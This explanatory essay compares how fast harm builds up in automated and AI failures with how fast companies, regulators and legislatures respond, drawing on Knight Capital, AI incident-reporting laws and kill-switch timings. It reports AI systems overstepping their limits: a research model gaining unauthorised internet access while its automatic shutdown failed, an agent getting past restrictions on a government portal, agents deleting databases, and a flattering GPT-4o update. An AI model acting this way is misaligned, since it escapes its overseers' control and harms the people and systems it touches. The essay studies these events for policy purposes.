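Knight Capital's staff saw that something was wrong when the market opened, but the firm still lost more than $460 million because they took 45 minutes to stop the router. The damage from a failure depends on how fast harm builds up and how long people take to detect the failure, decide what to do and stop it. A common worry about AI is that harm now builds up faster than companies, regulators and courts can respond.

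### Steady harm and spreading harm

If harm builds up at a steady rate, the total is the rate multiplied by the response time. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. At that rate, the loss would have been about $100 million if the router had been stopped after ten minutes, and about $6 million if it had been stopped after 35 seconds. The unwanted positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute, so they would have passed the account's $2 million limit in about a second.

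Some harm spreads, as when each infected computer infects others. If the harm doubles at a constant rate, the total by the time an institution responds is the initial harm × 2^(response time / doubling time). The table compares a failure that affects one new account every hour with one that starts with a single account and doubles every hour.

| Response time | Accounts affected, steady | Accounts affected, spreading |
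|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 3 | 8 |
| 6 hours | 6 | 64 |
| 12 hours | 12 | 4,096 |
| 24 hours | 24 | about 16.8 million |

Cutting the response time from 12 hours to 6 halves the steady harm but prevents 98% of the spreading harm. Real outbreaks slow down as they run out of targets, so the formula describes only their early stage.

Software incidents can double in size within seconds. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes a self-copying program that spread across the internet in January 2003. The number of infected computers doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first, and the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. At the initial rate, a 35-second delay allowed 17-fold growth. Slammer did not involve AI, and most documented AI failures have not spread this way. For example, GPT-4o flattered each user separately, and Replit's agent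 deleted a single database.

Neither formula helps when the harm is done almost at once. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so even a 35-second response would have come too late. In such cases, it helps to prevent the action or be able to undo it.

### What makes harm build up faster

Software can act faster than people can check it. In its order against Knight, the SEC warned that without proper controls, the speed of automated trading can turn a manageable error into an extreme event. Knight's main monitoring tool raised no automatic alarms, so staff had to watch it. It also fell behind during heavy trading, making its figures less accurate just when staff most needed them. Knight had software that automatically shut down some of one trading group's strategies when they passed a loss limit, but it had nothing similar for the router.

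When one model serves many people, they are all exposed to its faults at once, whereas human advisers rarely all start making the same mistake on the same day. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT when OpenAI released the flattering update. If each of them had one conversation a week and one conversation in 10,000 did harm, there would be 50,000 harmful conversations a week, or about 7,000 for each day the update stayed in place.

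Broad permissions, such as those of the token at PocketOS, increase the damage each action can do. Links between systems can spread the damage. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system affect one another in ways its operators do not expect. In a tightly coupled system, one step leads quickly to the next, leaving little time to intervene. Knight's router had both properties. When technicians tried to fix it, they spread the fault to seven more servers. The harm also reached other traders. In 37 stocks, Knight's orders made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%.

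Perrow also argued that organisations have trouble managing such systems because they need both local improvisation and central control. People on the spot have to improvise when parts of the system interact unexpectedly, while tight coupling requires fast, rehearsed responses directed from the centre. An alternative is to loosen the coupling, as Railway did by delaying deletions, although customers who want their data gone then have to wait.

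AI agents can tighten the coupling between ordinary office systems, leaving people less time to catch errors. An employee who copies figures from an email into a payment system may notice an odd amount, and works slowly enough for a colleague to object. An agent connected to both systems can make the payment within seconds.

### How fast companies can stop a system

OpenAI published unusually detailed timings for a failure on 20 September 2026, when a research model gained unauthorised access to the internet. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

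OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The company built it to stop output even if the system itself goes down. In September, this step took two and a half hours. The 35 seconds exclude the time needed to detect a problem and decide to act. If those again took 18 minutes, the whole response would take about 19 minutes, compared with about 2 hours 48 minutes in September, and nearly all the remaining delay would come before anyone decided to stop the model. The 35-second figure applies only to OpenAI's research systems, so it does not show how fast the company could stop a faulty model that customers are using.

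Companies can also pause work before a failure reaches the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways when a limited number of employees used it. The company's existing tests had not caught these failures, so it suspended access and built new tests from what it had learned. The cautious internal release exposed a gap between test results and behavior in use with fairly little harm.

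In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its development for two weeks, its first pause for safety reasons. Fortune (2026) reports that an unreleased model called Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's policy, which committed the company to pausing at that level. A rule agreed in advance shortens the decision, because staff only have to establish whether the model has reached that level.

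A longer list of safeguards followed the September failure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It also postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra during that pause. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI was weighing that against unauthorised behaviour. In 2025, the company had released a GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease.

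These examples show that a company can act within seconds, hours or days if it has prepared. In their framework *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) argued that some catastrophic risks may emerge only after release, so developers should plan a range of corrections beforehand, up to an emergency shutdown. But a voluntary pause depends on the company's own judgement, and a company under commercial pressure may set too low a standard for resuming deployment.

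### Reporting deadlines

Public institutions work to much longer deadlines. The table compares the main legal deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents with the 45 minutes Knight took to stop its router.

| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline | Multiple of 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | 15 days | 480 |
| EU AI Act | Death | 10 days | 320 |
| EU AI Act | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days | 64 |
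| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 160 |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | 480 |
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 32 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | 96 |

The AI Act's deadlines come from the European Commission's *Article 73*, the official text of the Act's reporting rule, which covers "high-risk" systems such as some of those used in hiring or education. Developers of general-purpose models can voluntarily follow the code of practice to comply with other parts of the Act. The code's deadlines for infrastructure failures, deaths and other serious harm match the Act's deadlines in the table. California's deadlines come from the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack, and New York's deadline comes from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by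 the law firm Wiley. Both states' laws apply to developers of the most advanced models.

Some of these rules have not yet taken effect in practice. California's has applied since January 2026, and New York's starts on 1 January 2027. The EU's duty to report incidents with high-risk systems formally began on 2 August 2026, but a month earlier the EU had postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays those rules to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. With a few exceptions, systems already on the market by those dates come under the Act only if their makers later change them significantly. The reporting duty therefore appears to cover almost nothing until the end of 2027.

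Even when they apply, none of these deadlines could contain a failure like Knight's, because they start when a company learns of the incident, and the harm may be over by then. After a report, European authorities have another seven days to take appropriate measures. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting instead as an early warning system that lets authorities identify harmful patterns, and as a way to hold providers responsible. Until a provider has told the authorities, the Act also forbids it to investigate by altering the system in ways that could obscure the cause, which protects evidence needed to learn from the incident.

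A fair test of a reporting law is therefore whether it helps prevent the next incident. Reports from three hospitals about a faulty medical system could protect hundreds of other hospitals, even if each report arrived two weeks late. California's law may be weak here because it exempts the reports from public records requests. From 2027, the state will publish an anonymized annual summary, which may leave out the technical detail that other developers need.

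The definitions of incidents also limit what institutions can learn. In California, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury, catastrophic harm or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government portal for health statistics, and TechSpot reports that the authorities learned of it only in September. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached individual patients' records. An event like this might not count as a critical safety incident, although officials who run similar websites would want to know about it.

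The penalties are also small for large companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, amendments cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, in line with California's. New York's definition of a large developer requires annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum first fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. IRMI, an insurance-education company, notes that people cannot sue under the Act, which leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general.

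### Rules that take years

Investigations and legislation take much longer than incident reports. The durations below have different starting points, so they show the range of response times but don't rank the institutions by speed.

| Action | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order restricting two Anthropic models | Order, 12 June 2026 | Company disables access | Same day |
| EU ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images | Signing, July 2026 | In effect, December 2026 | Under 5 months |
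| EU law postponing the high-risk rules | Proposal, November 2025 | In force, July 2026 | 8 months |
| SEC order against Knight | Failure, August 2012 | Order, October 2013 | 14 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | Passage, June 2025 | In effect, January 2027 | About 18 months |
| EU high-risk rules | Proposal, April 2021 | First rules in effect, December 2027 | More than 6 years |

If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 100 times as long in two years. A rule designed for agents that can finish tasks that take a working week would then apply to agents that can finish tasks that take about two working years. The seven-month doubling time in METR's original paper would give an increase of about 11-fold, which is still a big change for such a rule.

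A hundredfold longer task horizon does not imply a hundred times as much harm. Some rules also stay useful for longer than others as capabilities grow. A duty to report deaths within ten days makes sense whatever the system can do, but a list of permitted tests may be out of date before it takes effect, because models saturate tests and testers replace them. New York's amendment replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with one based on revenue. Legislators won't have to revise the new definition each time training becomes cheaper, but it may not cover a small company with a dangerous model.

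The European Commission proposed the AI Act before ChatGPT existed, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The EU later postponed the first high-risk rules by 16 months, partly because the bodies that write technical standards and the national authorities meant to oversee compliance were behind schedule. At the November doubling time, time horizons would grow about 22-fold in those 16 months.

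But the same institutions moved quickly when they had a deadline. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators separated the AI changes from a larger package and fast-tracked them so that the postponement would take effect before August. The long timetable for the high-risk rules was therefore partly a choice. Inaction in the US can also reflect a decision. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that President Trump said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

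### Reasons to think institutions can keep up

After the stock market crash of October 1987, US exchanges introduced circuit breakers, which automatically suspend trading when prices fall too far. Under the current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index before mid-afternoon stops trading for 15 minutes. The regulator does the slow work of setting the rule in advance, so software can apply it immediately. A public body could do the same for AI, for example by requiring every agent that can make payments to stop at a spending limit.

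However, such a defence reacts only to what it measures. Knight's errors did not make the whole market fall by 7%, and its own account limit was not connected to any automatic control. The SEC had adopted a rule requiring trading firms to have automatic controls in November 2010, 21 months before the failure, but Knight had not complied with it. In this case, the regulator made its rule early enough, but compliance and supervision failed.

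The US government's order to Anthropic shows that a public institution can act within a day. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter to the company on 12 June that required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access its Mythos and Fable models. The Commerce Department used existing powers, so it did not need a new law from Congress. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that day. The company had launched them only days earlier and, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), could not easily restrict them by nationality alone.

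The order was fast but imprecise. A restriction on foreigners became a shutdown for everyone, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July after the government relaxed the controls, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. A government can act this quickly only if a company runs the model on its own computers, because nobody can recall all the copies of a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

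In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that institutions have more time than test scores suggest. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. They expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity, because organisations have to change how they work and high-stakes fields demand evidence of safety. They cite survey findings that about 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. If they are right, a 100-fold increase in time horizons over two years would produce a much smaller change in what AI does in hospitals or banks, and regulators could learn from early, limited uses.

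The small effects in the Danish and company surveys fit this view, although those surveys mostly predate capable agents. Slow adoption also gives less protection against changes to products that people already use. OpenAI's update that made ChatGPT more flattering reached users within about a day because they already used the product and staff needed no retraining.

### Reasons to think they cannot

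Personal agents have spread quickly. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up its Muse agent in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026). Some of these agents can send emails and spend money, so how quickly people adopt them matters more than it would for a tool that only answers questions.

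Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that setting up an agent is easy, and that someone who uses it to compare shoes has given it little control over their life. The Muse figure does not measure how often people use the agent or what they let it do. Other companies can also slow the spread of such products. TechSpot reports that Amazon has blocked Meta's agent from its shop, although a shop may do this to protect its own business as much as its customers. The uptake weakens the claim that consumer products take decades to be adopted, but it is little evidence about hospitals, where mistakes do more harm and Epic's older sepsis model stayed in use for years after its replacement appeared.

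The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio chaired and about 30 countries supported, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before they have good evidence about a risk may make useless or unnecessary rules, but if they wait, the harm may come first. Fast progress makes the dilemma worse because evidence about one generation of models goes out of date sooner, as happened with the randomised trials.

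The June order illustrates the downside of acting early. The government withdrew two models because of security concerns and allowed their return 19 days later. Hua's study of developers found little measurable effect on how much code they merged, but it could not measure the harm to other customers or determine whether the withdrawal prevented any attacks.

Governments can reduce the dilemma but not resolve it. They can require companies to collect evidence now, through incident reports and independent tests, and decide in advance what results would trigger stricter rules. OpenAI's August pause followed that pattern within one company. But this approach works only if tests detect the danger in time, and OpenAI's tests missed the failures that its employees later found in the long-running model. Measurements can also be too imprecise to show whether a threshold has been crossed, as with the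 twofold acceleration in Anthropic's policy.

### Which incidents outran whom

The documented incidents give the claim that institutions are too slow only partial support.

| Incident | Operator's response | Public institution's response |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | 45 minutes to stop the router | Rule already in place; penalty after 14 months |
| GPT-4o | About five days to restore the old model | None needed to stop it |
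| Replit and PocketOS | Too late to prevent the deletions | None needed to stop them |
| OpenAI's research model | More than two and a half hours | None needed to stop it |
| Australian health statistics portal | Timing not public | Authorities learned about three months later |
| Minab | The military was the operator | No published inquiry after nearly eight months |

In the first four rows, the only party too slow to respond was the company running the system, or its customer. No public body could have stepped in during the nine seconds at PocketOS or the 45 minutes at Knight, and a faster legislature would not have changed that. Laws can help by requiring operators to install limits and off switches beforehand, but only if someone checks that they work. Knight's chief executive had certified its controls for 2012, and the SEC later found the certification defective.

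Events did move faster than public institutions in the Australian portal and Minab cases. In Australia, the government did not know for months that an agent had got past its restrictions. At Minab, the military, which was both the operator and a public institution, struck the school before anyone corrected its records. Harm did not have to double every few hours for institutions to fall behind in either case. A faster off switch would not have alerted the Australian authorities to the agent or helped military planners learn that the building was a school.

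Institutions can also respond too slowly to failures that develop gradually. Epic's first sepsis model had been on the market for about three years when Wong, Otles and colleagues published their test of it. Hospitals could have switched the model off in minutes, but they first needed evidence that it was failing.
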